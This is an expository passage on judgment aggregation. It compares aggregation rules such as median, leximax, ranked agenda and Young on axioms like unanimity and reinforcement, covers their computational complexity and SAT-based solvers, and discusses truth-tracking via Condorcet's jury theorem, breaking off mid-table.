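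Majority preservation is not a neutral test of these rules, however, because it requires that only the number of people on each side matter whenever the majorities are consistent, and scoring rules deny this. Someone who thinks that the gap between b and a in a voter's ranking carries information has no reason to ignore it just because the majorities do not form a cycle. Dietrich acknowledges that this use of intensity is notoriously controversial, and notes that the Borda rule can also be defended on axiomatic grounds that do not rely on it.

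This defence works better for reversal scoring than for the valve example, where the new distance captures nothing that the majorities miss. Duddy and Piggins wanted to avoid counting one disagreement twice, but on this agenda their distance measures only whether two inspectors agree completely, so it is the same for small and large disagreements.

Duddy, Piggins and Zwicker give a further argument for the Borda rule, one that does not depend on intensity. Suppose four voters have the rankings a, b, c, d; b, c, d, a; c, d, a, b; and d, a, b, c. Each option occupies each place once, so the rankings are balanced and the group as a whole seems to have no reason to favour any option. In one of their examples, the majority ranking of thirty voters is b, a, c, d. Adding two such groups of four changes it to a, b, c, d, but the Borda ranking stays the same because every option gains the same number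 of points. A defender of majority rule can still object that the added voters are not balanced between a and b, since six of the eight prefer a.

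## Which desirable properties each rule keeps

Majority preservation is one of six properties on which Lang and colleagues compare ten rules. They looked for properties that separate the rules, since all ten satisfy weak conditions such as anonymity and all ten violate independence. Because the rules can return ties, the definitions have to cover several outcomes at once:

- Majority preservation: if the majority set is consistent, the rule returns that set and nothing else. If tied votes leave gaps in it, the rule returns every consistent way of filling them.
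- Weak unanimity: an answer that every member gives is part of at least one outcome.
- Strong unanimity: an answer that every member gives is part of every outcome.
- Monotonicity: if an answer is part of every outcome, it remains so when another member switches to it and changes nothing else.
- Homogeneity: multiplying the group by any number leaves the outcomes unchanged.
- Reinforcement: if two groups share some outcomes, the merged group gets exactly those.

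Reinforcement implies homogeneity, because a group and its exact copy share all their outcomes.

| Rule | Majority preservation | Weak unanimity | Strong unanimity | Monotonicity | Homogeneity | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Slater | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Median | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranked agenda | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
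| Leximax | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Young | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minimal profile change | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Duddy and Piggins's distance | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MaxHamming | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reversal scoring | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A "no" means that the rule fails on at least one agenda, not on all of them.

### Overruling a unanimous vote

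Six of the ten rules fail even the weak version of unanimity. Suppose three historians studying a famine all think there was a drought. For each of four valleys, they also judge whether the wheat failed, whether the barley failed, and whether it is true that if there was a drought, at least one of the two crops failed. This last claim is false only if there was a drought and both crops survived. Each historian's answers are the same from valley to valley.

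| | Drought | If drought, wheat or barley failed | Wheat failed | Barley failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historian 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Historian 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Historian 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (3) | Yes (2) | No (2) | No (2) |

The majority answers contradict one another in every valley. Rejecting the drought removes all four contradictions. No historian supports that answer, but each valley keeps its three majorities of two, so the total support is 4 × 6 = 24. If the group accepts the drought, it has to overrule one majority in each valley, so each valley contributes at most 5 and the total is at most 3 + 4 × 5 = 23. Under the median rule, the group therefore concludes that there was no drought.

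Lang and colleagues use a version with three such valleys to show that the Slater and minimal profile change rules fail unanimity. The median rule would return a tie at 18 with three valleys, so it overrules the historians only when there is a fourth.

A supporter of the median rule could say that the group's other answers are evidence against the drought. Most of the historians think a drought would have destroyed a crop, and in every valley most think the wheat survived and most think the barley did. But none of the historians reasons this way. The two who think a drought would have destroyed a crop also think one was destroyed, and disagree only about which.

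Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013) call such cases a "difficulty" in *Unanimity Overruled* and prove that the Condorcet rule can return an outcome that overrules a unanimous answer exactly when some minimal inconsistent set has four or more members. If every such set has at most three members, the rule overrules a majority answer only when at most two other majority answers together contradict it. Some member holds those other answers and must reject the overruled one, so the vote for it was not unanimous.

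The agendas of the court and the panel of seventeen are therefore safe, but the historians' agenda is not, because in each valley four answers, on the drought, the conditional claim and the survival of each crop, are jointly inconsistent.

Nehring and colleagues also ask whether a group that votes on questions in a fixed order can choose an order that never overrules a unanimous judgment. A group ranking options can do this by comparing one option with all the others, then a second option with all those that remain, and so on. For many other agendas no order works. If judges vote on the obligation, the action, the legal doctrine and liability, they may all agree on whichever question comes last, while the three earlier results force the opposite answer.

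The median rule never overrules a unanimous preference when the judgments are rankings. If everybody prefers c to d but a ranking puts d higher, swapping the two gains support on that pair. The swap loses no support on comparisons with the options in between, because anyone who prefers d to some option z also prefers c to z, and anyone who prefers z to c also prefers z to d.

Supporters of the ranked agenda rule would resolve the historians' case by adopting unanimous answers first. These answers can never conflict, because every member holds all of them. The historians then accept the drought, but the rule must still reject one of three equally large majorities in each valley, which leaves 3⁴ = 81 tied outcomes. Leximax returns the same 81, whereas the median rule returns only one.

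The additive majority rules of Nehring and Pivato can also protect a unanimous answer. With squared margins, the drought counts for 9 and the four disputed valleys together count for 4, so the historians accept the drought. But with ten disputed valleys, the rule would again reject their unanimous answer.

The other rules that fail unanimity do so for different reasons. MaxHamming can reject a shared answer to reach a compromise. Suppose one inspector says that four valves are all open and another says that they are all closed. Both agree that all four are in the same position. The rule declares two valves open and two closed, rejecting the one claim on which the inspectors agree.

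Reversal scoring can reject a proposition that every member accepts, because it may give rejections higher scores than acceptances. In an example from Lang and colleagues, three members each accept a different four of twelve propositions, and all three accept a thirteenth. The only other permitted judgment set rejects everything. A member must change five answers to reverse an acceptance, but eight to reverse a rejection. Rejecting everything therefore scores 192, against 163 for each member's own judgment set, so the group rejects even the thirteenth proposition.

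### Two surprising failures

When applied to rankings, reversal scoring gives the Borda rule, which is monotonic. Lang and colleagues were therefore surprised to find that reversal scoring is not monotonic in general. Their example has two members, fourteen propositions and 29 permitted judgment sets. One member accepts every proposition and the other rejects them all. The rule returns four tied outcomes, all of which reject the first proposition. If the first member switches to rejecting that proposition, the rule accepts it, even though both members now reject it.

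This happens because her change of mind alters the scores of answers she has not changed. Each of those thirteen answers scored 2 before. Afterwards nine score 1 and four score 3, because she is now closer to some of the permitted judgment sets and further from others. On rankings, by contrast, changing a single comparison means swapping two neighbouring options, so one gains a Borda point, the other loses one, and the other options' scores stay the same.

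The minimal profile change rule also fails monotonicity. The repair that makes the majorities consistent with the fewest changes may leave a particular member's answer unchanged. If she switches to the group's answer, the same repair needs one more change, and a different repair that leads to the opposite answer can need equally few changes.

The same rule fails homogeneity. In an example with eleven experts judging the panel's propositions A to D, three accept everything, three accept only the two wells (A and B), four accept only the filter failure (C), and one rejects everything. The majorities are 6 to 5 for each well, 7 to 4 for C, and 8 to 3 against D. Overturning the majorities for both wells takes two changes in total, and so does overturning the majority for C, so the rule returns a tie. If we double the panel, the majorities become 12 to 10 for each well and 14 to 8 for C. One change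 is enough to tie the vote on each well, but C now needs three, so the rule selects only the outcome that rejects both wells.

The Young rule has a similar problem because it can remove only whole people. Suppose it has to overturn four majorities of one vote each, and everyone it could usefully remove accepts three of the four propositions. Removing two people is never enough, so it has to remove three. If the group doubles, it needs to remove only four people, each of whom rejects a different proposition. An alternative outcome that requires three removals at first and six after doubling therefore ties in the original group but loses in the doubled one. Arguably, the outcome should depend only on the share of the group that holds each view, but under these two rules it also depends on the exact number of people.

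### Merging two groups

Among the seven rules that preserve consistent majorities, only the median rule satisfies reinforcement. The ranked agenda and leximax rules fail it, for example, with two panels of nineteen experts who vote on propositions A to D. In the first panel, seven experts accept all four, three accept only A and B, three accept only A, and six accept only C. The second panel votes the same way, except that the three experts who accepted only A are replaced by three who accept only B.

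| Support | Yes to A | Yes to B | Yes to C | No to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 13 | 10 | 13 | 12 |
| Second panel | 10 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Both together | 23 | 23 | 26 | 24 |

In each panel, a well and the filters get thirteen votes each. Together these imply D, so both rules overrule the twelve who reject it and accept all four propositions. In the merged panel, the majority against D is larger than the majority for either well. Both rules accept only C and deny the leak that each panel had found.

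Under the median rule, all three groups accept everything. The rule satisfies reinforcement because it adds up support. Every scoring rule and every rule that minimises a sum of distances also satisfies reinforcement.

MaxHamming minimises the largest distance instead, and it fails reinforcement more mildly. When two groups merge, the outcomes they share always remain, but others can be added. For example, if two people disagree on each of three unrelated questions, the rule returns the six judgment sets that neither of them holds. If someone who holds one of those six joins them, the rule returns five outcomes instead of only hers.

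Young and Levenglick (1977) proved in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* that the Kemeny rule is the only rule for rankings that satisfies reinforcement, neutrality between the options, and a condition about neighbouring options. Under that condition, if a majority prefers x to y, no winning ranking may put y directly above x. If x and y tie, swapping them in a winning ranking where they are neighbours must produce another winning ranking.

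Majority preservation and reinforcement together imply this condition, although majority preservation applies only when the majorities are consistent. Suppose a winning ranking puts y directly above x although a majority prefers x. Suppose also that the group merges with a much larger one whose majorities match that ranking, except that x and y are tied. By majority preservation, both the original ranking and the same ranking with x and y swapped win in the larger group alone. By reinforcement, the original ranking must still win after the merger. But the merged majorities are consistent and put x above y, so majority preservation excludes the original ranking. A similar argument covers ties.

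Lang and colleagues conclude that a majority-preserving rule that treats the options alike on rankings can satisfy reinforcement only if it becomes the Kemeny rule on rankings. The other six majority-preserving rules do not become the Kemeny rule, so they all fail reinforcement.

The theorem depends on the group returning a ranking. Young and Levenglick show that if the group returns only a winner, no rule can satisfy reinforcement and always elect an option that beats every other. The Kemeny rule avoids this result because two groups that agree on the winner may still rank the other options differently. When they do, reinforcement for winners still requires the merged group to elect the same option, but reinforcement for rankings does not apply.

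Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, used a computer search to show that the conflict over winners is unavoidable with three candidates and eight voters. With seven voters or fewer, certain refinements of maximin avoid it.

Young and Levenglick's theorem does not show that the median rule is the only reasonable choice on other agendas. In the contract case, leximax and the median rule both overrule the smallest of the three majorities, so they always agree and leximax also satisfies reinforcement. A weighted median rule that gives liability extra weight would also follow consistent majorities and satisfy reinforcement. Neutrality rules out such weights for rankings but not for most other agendas, where Nehring and Pivato's characterisation uses supermajority efficiency instead.

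### Keeping unrelated questions apart

*Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation* (Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic, 2016) weakens independence to a condition called agenda separability, which applies only between unrelated parts of an agenda. Two parts are unrelated if every consistent set of answers to one is compatible with every consistent set of answers to the other. Agenda separability works much like Nehring and Pivato's decomposition. In the paper's motivating example, a group labels photographs, and its answer on whether the first picture shows Paris should not depend on what the labellers say about a second picture that might show Rome.

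The Condorcet, Slater, median, ranked agenda, minimal profile change and reversal scoring rules all satisfy this condition, and so does the rule based on Duddy and Piggins's distance. Leximax was not among the rules tested, but it also passes, because improving either part would improve the whole. The Young rule fails, as the panel's tie over the dredging showed.

MaxHamming fails because a vote on an unrelated question can change its result on the contract. On the contract case alone, it returns a tie between the three judges' own views. Suppose the judges also vote on whether to sit next Monday, and only judge 3 is against it. The rule then returns one outcome: the court sits on Monday and adopts judge 3's view of the contract. Because judge 3 loses the vote about Monday, any other view of the contract would put the outcome at distance 3 from at least one judge.

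Agenda separability is no help in choosing between rules for rankings, because comparisons among three or more options never split into unrelated parts. It applies to variants of other familiar problems, such as electing a committee with fixed numbers of men and women.

Lang and colleagues also define a stricter version for parts that share some questions but are otherwise unrelated. If the separate outcomes agree on the shared questions, the rule must combine them. Of the rules they test, only the Condorcet and ranked agenda rules satisfy this.

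Suppose three engineers investigate a blackout using an agenda with two parts. The first part asks whether lightning struck, and the second asks whether the generator failed. Both parts also ask whether the lights went out, whether the alarm sounded, and whether each of these follows if the suspected cause occurred. The first engineer accepts every claim, the second accepts only the four conditional claims, and the third accepts only that lightning struck and that the generator failed.

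Every majority is two to one. In each part taken separately, the median rule rejects the cause and both effects (the lights going out and the alarm sounding), because this overrules only one majority. On the whole agenda, rejecting both causes overrules two majorities, and so does accepting both effects, so the rule returns a tie. Slater and leximax do the same. This seems less of a defect than MaxHamming's mistake, since both parts of the inquiry bear on the same two effects, and combining them may reasonably change the conclusion.

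### Which rules come out ahead

Lang and colleagues compare the rules on six properties and say that one rule dominates another if it satisfies every property the other does and at least one more. The ranked agenda and leximax rules dominate the Condorcet, Slater, Young and minimal profile change rules. The median rule dominates the Slater and minimal profile change rules and the three rules that do not preserve consistent majorities. Only the median, ranked agenda and leximax rules are undominated. Lang and colleagues expected the median rule to do well but were more surprised by the success of the other two.

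They also acknowledge that the list of properties is somewhat arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. The ranked agenda and leximax rules would dominate the median rule if the list left out reinforcement, and the median rule would dominate both of them if it left out the two forms of unanimity instead. If we add the condition that exact duplicates of a proposition must not affect the other answers, the rule based on Duddy and Piggins's distance becomes undominated too, because the median rule fails this condition and the ranked agenda rule fails reinforcement.

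The comparison also depends on which rules it includes. It leaves out the plurality-voter rule, which adopts the judgment set held by the most members. This rule satisfies both forms of unanimity, because every outcome it returns is some member's own judgment set. It also satisfies monotonicity, homogeneity and reinforcement, because it counts only how many members hold each judgment set. That makes five of the six properties, as many as the ranked agenda rule satisfies, and none of the ten rules dominates it. But it ignores partial agreement between members, as its choice for the panel of seventeen showed.

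## How hard the outcomes are to compute

A group that has chosen a rule still has to compute its outcome. For the panel of seventeen, we could compare all 18 consistent judgment sets by hand, but each new proposition can double the number of sets. Fifty propositions allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of answers. A computer checking a billion combinations per second would need 13 days to check them all, and about 40 trillion years for a hundred propositions.

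Some rules avoid this search. A quota rule only requires counting the votes for each answer, and the average-voter rule only requires comparing the judgment sets that members submitted (three for the panel). Both are quick to compute even on huge agendas. A rule that can choose any consistent judgment set requires searching all of them unless there is a shortcut.

### NP and the classes above it

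Computer scientists usually count a method as quick if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a quick method can answer. The class NP contains those for which a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. The question "Does some consistent judgment set have a total support of at least 49?" is in NP, because anyone who finds such a set can show it to others, who only need to add up the votes to check it.

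The hardest questions in NP are called *NP-complete*. A quick method for one of them would give a quick method for every question in NP. The standard example is *satisfiability*, or SAT, the question of whether a logical formula can be true. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that NP-complete questions have no quick method.

Deciding whether the median rule accepts A is harder than deciding whether some set has enough support. Finding a consistent set that includes A and has a support of 49 doesn't settle the question, because another consistent set might have 50. Suppose the panel had a device that could answer any NP question instantly. Total support lies between 0 and 85, so the panel could find the maximum with at most seven questions by repeatedly halving the range. One more question would settle whether a set with that maximum includes A. The class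 Θ₂ᵖ contains the problems that can be solved quickly with such a device, using a number of questions that grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size.

Endriss and colleagues found the exact class of eleven rules on arbitrary agendas:

| Rules | Class | What would be enough for a quick method |
|---|---|---|
| Median, Slater, MaxHamming, Young, minimal profile change, reversal scoring | Θ₂ᵖ | A few NP questions |
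| Leximax | Δ₂ᵖ | Many NP questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers |
| Condorcet, ranked agenda | Σ₂ᵖ | A lucky guess at the outcome, and NP questions to check it |
| Smallest total or smallest maximum of Duddy and Piggins's distance | Θ₃ᵖ | A few Σ₂ᵖ questions |

Each class includes the ones above it, and each rule is as hard as any problem in its class. Computing leximax takes more questions than computing the median rule because the questions about each level of support depend on the answers about the previous level.

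Once we know the highest total support, any consistent set that reaches it is an outcome of the median rule. The Condorcet rule has no such score, so we have to check each possible outcome separately, by testing whether another consistent set keeps all the same majority answers and at least one more. Duddy and Piggins's distance is itself hard to compute, since two judgment sets are neighbours only if no consistent set lies between them.

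The outcome of the ranked agenda rule is hard to compute partly because answers can tie. *Complexity of the Winner Determination Problem in Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss and de Haan, 2015) shows that the complexity drops to Δ₂ᵖ if the group fixes a tie-breaking order in advance. The group can then go down the list and check whether each answer is consistent with those already adopted. An agenda with k propositions has 2k answers, so this takes at most 2k checks. Without a fixed order, the group has to find out whether any way of breaking the ties leads to a given answer, and twelve tied answers can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways.

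Outcomes can be much easier to compute for rankings than for other agendas. With a fixed tie-breaker, the ranked agenda rule is fast, because checking whether a new comparison completes a cycle is easy. Reversal scoring only requires adding up Borda points. The median and Slater rules remain in Θ₂ᵖ even for rankings.

### Three rankings are enough

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that the Kemeny rule, the median rule for rankings, is hard to compute when the number of voters is not fixed. It is easy with two voters, because each voter's own ranking is an outcome. In 2001 Dwork and colleagues showed that it is hard with four voters, or any larger even number, and asked whether it is also hard with three.

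That question stayed open until July 2026, when *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) and *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) independently answered it. With three voters, deciding whether some ranking has a total distance of at most a given number is NP-complete, even if every pair of options splits the voters two to one. In that case all margins are equal, so the Slater rule gives the same outcomes and is just as hard. Adding two voters with opposite rankings changes no margin, so the result extends to every larger odd number of voters.

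The proof for odd numbers of voters took longer because earlier proofs relied on tied pairs, which a ranking can put in either order without changing its total distance. With an odd number of voters, every pair has a majority. Peters starts from the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In his construction, each point becomes a block of options with exactly two internal orders that minimize distance, one for each group. Each link becomes two more options, which add less to the total distance if the link's endpoints are in different groups. A ranking with the smallest total distance therefore gives the best division. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the construction, and Peters simplified it and checked it with the proof assistant Lean.

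Madarasi also shows that, with three voters, it is hard to confirm that a proposed ranking is optimal. A voter can show that a ranking is not optimal by producing a better one, but there may be no short proof that an optimal ranking is optimal.

The problem becomes easy if every pairwise majority includes more than two-thirds of the voters. Any cycle among the majorities would then contain a cycle of three options, and at least one voter would have to belong to all three majorities, which is impossible for someone with a consistent ranking. The majorities therefore form a ranking, and the Kemeny rule returns it. Madarasi proves that, for every fixed number of voters from three up, the problem is NP-complete if the majorities only have to reach a level no higher than two-thirds.

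### What the hardness results assume

These results show how hard the rules are relative to other problems, not how many steps they take to compute. If P equalled NP, which nobody has ruled out, all four classes in the table would equal P and every rule would be computable in polynomial time.

Endriss and colleagues say that, if P and NP differ, a method for arbitrary agendas cannot avoid exponential running times in the worst case. That assumption rules out only running times bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Many growth rates lie between those and exponential ones, and a method with such a growth rate can still be far too slow to use. Exponential lower bounds often relied on the stronger *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which says that a restricted form of SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity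 theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Any bound that assumed the hypothesis has lost its support, but the classifications above did not use it.

### Handing the search to a solver

Programs that solve SAT problems are often fast in practice, although no known method is quick on every formula. Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo (2023), in *SAT-based Judgment Aggregation*, use them to compute nine rules. For the median rule, they write the task as a *maximum satisfiability* problem, which has conditions that must hold and others that can be broken at a cost. The constraint supplies the first kind. Each majority answer supplies one of the second kind, with its margin as the cost. For the three judges, the problem is:

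| Condition | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|
| No obligation, or no action, or liable | Not allowed |
| Not liable, or obligation | Not allowed |
| Not liable, or action | Not allowed |
| Obligation | 1 |
| Action | 1 |
| Not liable | 1 |

The last three conditions cannot all hold, so every judgment set breaks at least one of them. The sets 111, 100 and 010 each break one, and 000 breaks two. To find out whether the defendant can be liable, we add "liable" as a condition that must hold and solve the problem again. The minimum is still one broken condition, so the answer is yes. The same test with "not liable" also gives a minimum of one, which confirms that the verdict depends on a tie-breaker.

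The Slater rule gives every majority answer a weight of 1, whatever its margin. The Young rule needs an extra variable for each member, to record whether that member stays in the group, and gives each removal a weight of 1. Leximax requires solving one maximum satisfiability problem per level of support. Reversal scoring first requires solving a separate problem for each answer that each member gives, 85 in all for the panel.

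For the Condorcet and ranked agenda rules, Conati and colleagues use repeated guess and check. Suppose the panel wants to know whether any Condorcet outcome rejects the dredging (E):

1. The solver guesses a set that accepts A to D and rejects E. Accepting E as well would keep one more majority answer, so the guess fails. From now on, a guess must reject D, the one majority answer that the better set lacks.
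2. The solver guesses A and B only. Adding E again gives a better set. That set lacks C, so a guess must now also accept C.
3. The solver guesses C only. Adding E gives a better set, which lacks A and B, so a guess must also accept at least one of them.
4. No consistent set meets all these conditions, so every Condorcet outcome accepts E.

Each failed guess rules out many others, so the solver may need to check only a small fraction of the possible sets. Conati and colleagues outline a similar loop for finding successful misreports under the median rule, a problem in Σ₂ᵖ.

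### Tests on real and random rankings

De Haan and Slavkovik presented an earlier general program in *Answer Set Programming for Judgment Aggregation*. In answer set programming, the user describes a problem with logical rules and a solver finds the solutions. Conati and colleagues compared the two approaches on 405 sets of real rankings from the PrefLib collection, none of which had an option that beats every other. Each run was limited to 30 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory.

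| Rule | Solved with SAT methods | Solved with answer set programming |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 404 | 269 |
| Ranked agenda | 390 | 0 |
| Median | 385 | 37 |
| Slater | 378 | 177 |
| Leximax | 372 | 221 |
| Minimal profile change | 338 | 64 |
| Reversal scoring | 261 | 0 |
| Condorcet | 244 | 106 |
| MaxHamming | 63 | 35 |

The SAT methods did better than the older program on every rule, even though their task was harder. They had to decide whether an outcome with a given feature existed, while the older program only had to find one outcome.

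The complexity classes predict these results poorly. MaxHamming is in the same class as the median rule, but the solver finished only a sixth as many cases for it. The ranked agenda rule is in a higher class, but the solver did slightly better on it than on the median rule. However, the tasks were not all the same, since the Young and minimal profile change tasks were only to find a winner, not a full ranking. General methods can also fail where a simple one would work. For reversal scoring, the solver failed on 144 cases that simple addition would have solved.

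Conati and colleagues also generated random rankings by 1,000 voters. Under the median rule, their method could typically handle 80 options (3,160 pairwise propositions), while answer set programming could handle 15 (105 propositions). The number of voters does not affect the size of this problem, because the solver's input includes only the margins. It matters a great deal for the Young rule, where the solver could handle 150 options with 25 voters but at most 50 options with 50 voters.

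*Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, a longer journal article by Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo, adds methods based on integer programming, which optimises a sum over whole-number variables. Their methods again far outperformed answer set programming for all nine rules.

### Constraints that make the search easier

The hardness results allow any logical formula as a constraint. *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (De Haan, 2018) argues that this gives a "gloomy and misleading" impression, because the constraints groups face in practice often have a simpler structure.

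The simplest constraints consist of conditions that each involve at most two answers. Majority voting always gives consistent outcomes on these agendas, so the outcome of any rule that follows the majority whenever the majority is consistent can be computed quickly.

The law of contract and the panel's constraint, by contrast, consist of conditions of the form "if certain propositions are true, then another is true." On large agendas of this kind, the median and Slater rules remain in Θ₂ᵖ, but the ranked agenda rule with a fixed tie-breaker is quick to compute, because the group can check whether a new answer fits just by following the implications.

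De Haan's most useful form for the median rule is *decomposable negation normal form*. It builds the constraint from "and" and "or" in such a way that the parts joined by "and" never share a proposition. We can write the law of contract like this:

- obligation, and either (action and liable) or (no action and not liable); or
- no obligation, and not liable, and either action or no action.

We find the highest total support by adding the numbers for parts joined by "and" and taking the larger number for parts joined by "or". In the court case, the first line gives 2 + max(2 + 1, 1 + 2) = 5 and the second gives 1 + 2 + max(2, 1) = 5. The best total is 5, which all three tied outcomes reach. The number of steps grows with the length of the expression, not with the number of judgment sets it allows.

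Every constraint has an equivalent expression of this kind, but it may be extremely long. A group can convert its constraint before anyone votes and reuse the result whenever it faces the same agenda. The median, Slater, reversal scoring and ranked agenda rules are then quick to compute relative to the length of the expression, again with a fixed tie-breaker for the ranked agenda rule. De Haan shows that the conversion is manageable when the links between propositions are nearly tree-like, and that budget limits also have efficient expressions. For example, a council choosing among many projects can consider them one at a time and track only how much money is left.

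This form does not help with the Young or MaxHamming rules. MaxHamming is hard to compute even with no constraint, when majority voting would be quick and consistent. The difficulty comes from looking for a compromise that is close to every member's judgments.

### How much hardness should count against a rule

The difficulty of computing outcomes should hardly matter for a court or a small committee. Twenty propositions allow about a million combinations of judgments, which an ordinary computer can check in seconds. The difficulty arises only on large agendas with many connections between propositions, such as a ranking of a hundred options.

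Even there, a worst-case result is weak evidence about typical votes. Peters's construction turns a network of ten points into a profile with almost 900 million options. He chose such large blocks to keep the proof simple, and smaller hard cases surely exist, but there is no evidence that real voters would produce them. The PrefLib tests are better evidence about ordinary rankings, and in those tests the solver computed the median rule in 95% of cases.

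Hardness matters more when a group has a strict deadline. If the solver runs out of time, the group may have to accept a judgment set that is good but not optimal, and properties that the median rule has when computed exactly, such as reinforcement, may fail. The group could start from the average-voter outcome, whose total distance is at most twice the minimum, and replace it whenever anyone finds a consistent set with more support, which would be easy to check. But the losing side would have to accept that someone might find a better set after the deadline.

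## Which rules are most likely to find the truth

Whether a defendant had a contractual obligation is a question with a right answer, and a court can get it wrong. We can compare rules on such questions by how often they reach the right answer. The comparison needs an assumption about how people make mistakes, which most of the literature takes from a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

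Suppose a group with an odd number of members, at least three, votes on a single yes-or-no question. Each member is right with the same probability p, between one-half and 1, independently of the others. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is 0.6, that probability is 0.648 for a group of three, 0.753 for a group of eleven and 0.979 for a group of 101.

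The theorem covers one question at a time. In *Democratic answers to complex questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) extended it to conclusions that depend on several premises, and asked whether a group should vote on the premises or on the conclusion.

### Three judges who are right 70% of the time

Suppose each of the three judges is right about the obligation with probability 0.7 and right about the action with probability 0.7, whatever the truth is. All these judgments are independent of one another, and each judge derives her verdict from her two findings. The majority is then right about any one premise with probability

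0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If both premises are true, the defendant is liable. The premise-based procedure reaches that verdict only if a majority accepts each premise, which has probability 0.784² = 0.615. A single judge accepts both premises with probability 0.7² = 0.49, so a majority votes for liability with probability 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 = 0.485.

If exactly one premise is true, the premise-based procedure reaches the wrong conclusion only if it accepts both premises, which happens with probability 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.169. A single judge makes this mistake with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and a majority of three judges avoids it with probability 0.886. If neither premise is true, the procedure wrongly accepts both with probability 0.216² = 0.047, and a single judge does so with probability 0.3² = 0.09.

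| True premises | Premise-based procedure right | Conclusion-based procedure right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.615 | 0.485 |
| Exactly one | 0.831 | 0.886 |
| Neither | 0.953 | 0.977 |

The two procedures disagree only when majorities accept both premises but reject liability. The premise-based procedure then finds the defendant liable, so it is more accurate when he is liable and less accurate when he is not. If each premise is true in half of all cases, independently of the other, the two procedures are almost equally accurate, at 0.807 and 0.809. If each is true in 60% of cases, the premise-based procedure is more accurate, at 0.773 to the other's 0.756.

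*Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of Bovens and Rabinowicz's work, finds that the premise-based procedure is more accurate for most combinations of group size, competence and how often the premises are true. The conclusion-based procedure tends to be more accurate when the group is small, its members are not very competent and the premises are seldom true. In those conditions, people often reach a correct "no" for the wrong reasons, for example by rejecting the true premise and accepting the false one.

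### Right for the right reasons

Such lucky verdicts do not count if the court must also get its reasons right. The premise-based procedure then succeeds with probability 0.615 in every row of the table. The conclusion-based procedure gives no reasons, so Bovens and Rabinowicz count it as successful only if a majority of the judges are each right about both premises, which has probability 0.485. This can never exceed the premise-based procedure's probability of success, because if most judges are right about both premises, most are right about each one.

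Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, call this comparison unfair because it counts every case without such a majority as a failure. They would let the group adopt the most common judgment set, as the plurality-voter rule does, and break ties in favour of the member listed first. For our three judges, this raises the probability of being right about everything from 0.485 to 0.565, still below 0.615.

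Hartmann and Sprenger prove that the premise-based procedure is at least as likely to get every answer right as any other rule in a large class, which they call *unbiased* rules. They assume that the premises are logically independent and determine the conclusion, and that members judge each premise independently with the same competence, which is above one-half. If every member reverses their answer on a premise, and the constraint is rewritten to match, an unbiased rule reverses the group's answer on that premise and changes nothing else. The median rule is unbiased except when there are ties.

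A court that cares only about the verdict may still prefer another procedure. Suppose each premise was as likely to be true as false before the judges voted, and they then accept each by two to one. The obligation and the action now each have a probability of 0.7. The most probable pair of findings is that both premises are true, at 0.49, compared with 0.21 for each pair with one true premise and 0.09 for neither. But the defendant is liable only if both are true, so the probability that he is not liable is 0.51, and the judgment set most likely to be entirely right contains the less likely verdict.

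Correct reasons matter more for some decisions than for others. Hartmann and Sprenger point out that a rejected job applicant can contest a decision that rests on a false reason, even if she was unsuitable on other grounds. But a city council that rightly decides not to build a harbour may be no worse off if its reasons were mistaken.

### Large groups and the weight of the conclusion

The choice of procedure can matter far more in large groups. Suppose 101 judges each have a 0.6 probability of being right about each premise, and both premises are true. The probability that the group finds the defendant liable is about 0.96 under the premise-based procedure and about 0.002 under the conclusion-based procedure. On average, only 36% of the judges accept both premises, so a majority against liability becomes almost certain as the group grows.

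*The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (List, 2005) shows that if both premises are true and members' competence on each is above one-half but below √0.5 (about 0.707), the probability of contradictory majorities approaches 1 as the group grows. If competence is above 0.707 or a premise is false, that probability approaches 0. The threshold rises with more premises, to 0.871 for five and 0.933 for ten, because a member has to be right about all of them to accept a true conclusion.

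The median rule falls between the two procedures because it counts votes on the premises and on the conclusion equally. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, study a family of distance-based rules that give each premise a weight of 1 and the conclusion a weight of t. When majorities accept both premises but reject the conclusion, such a rule accepts the conclusion if the margin on each premise is larger than t times the margin against the conclusion.

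If both premises are true and the group is large, the share of members who accept each premise is close to p, and the share who accept the conclusion is close to p². The margin in favor of each premise is therefore close to 2p − 1, and the margin against the conclusion is close to 1 − 2p². For the median rule, t is 1, so the group gets the conclusion right if 2p − 1 > 1 − 2p². This simplifies to p + p² > 1, which requires p to be above about 0.618.

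| Weight of the conclusion (t) | Rule | Competence needed when both premises are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Premise-based procedure | above 0.5 |
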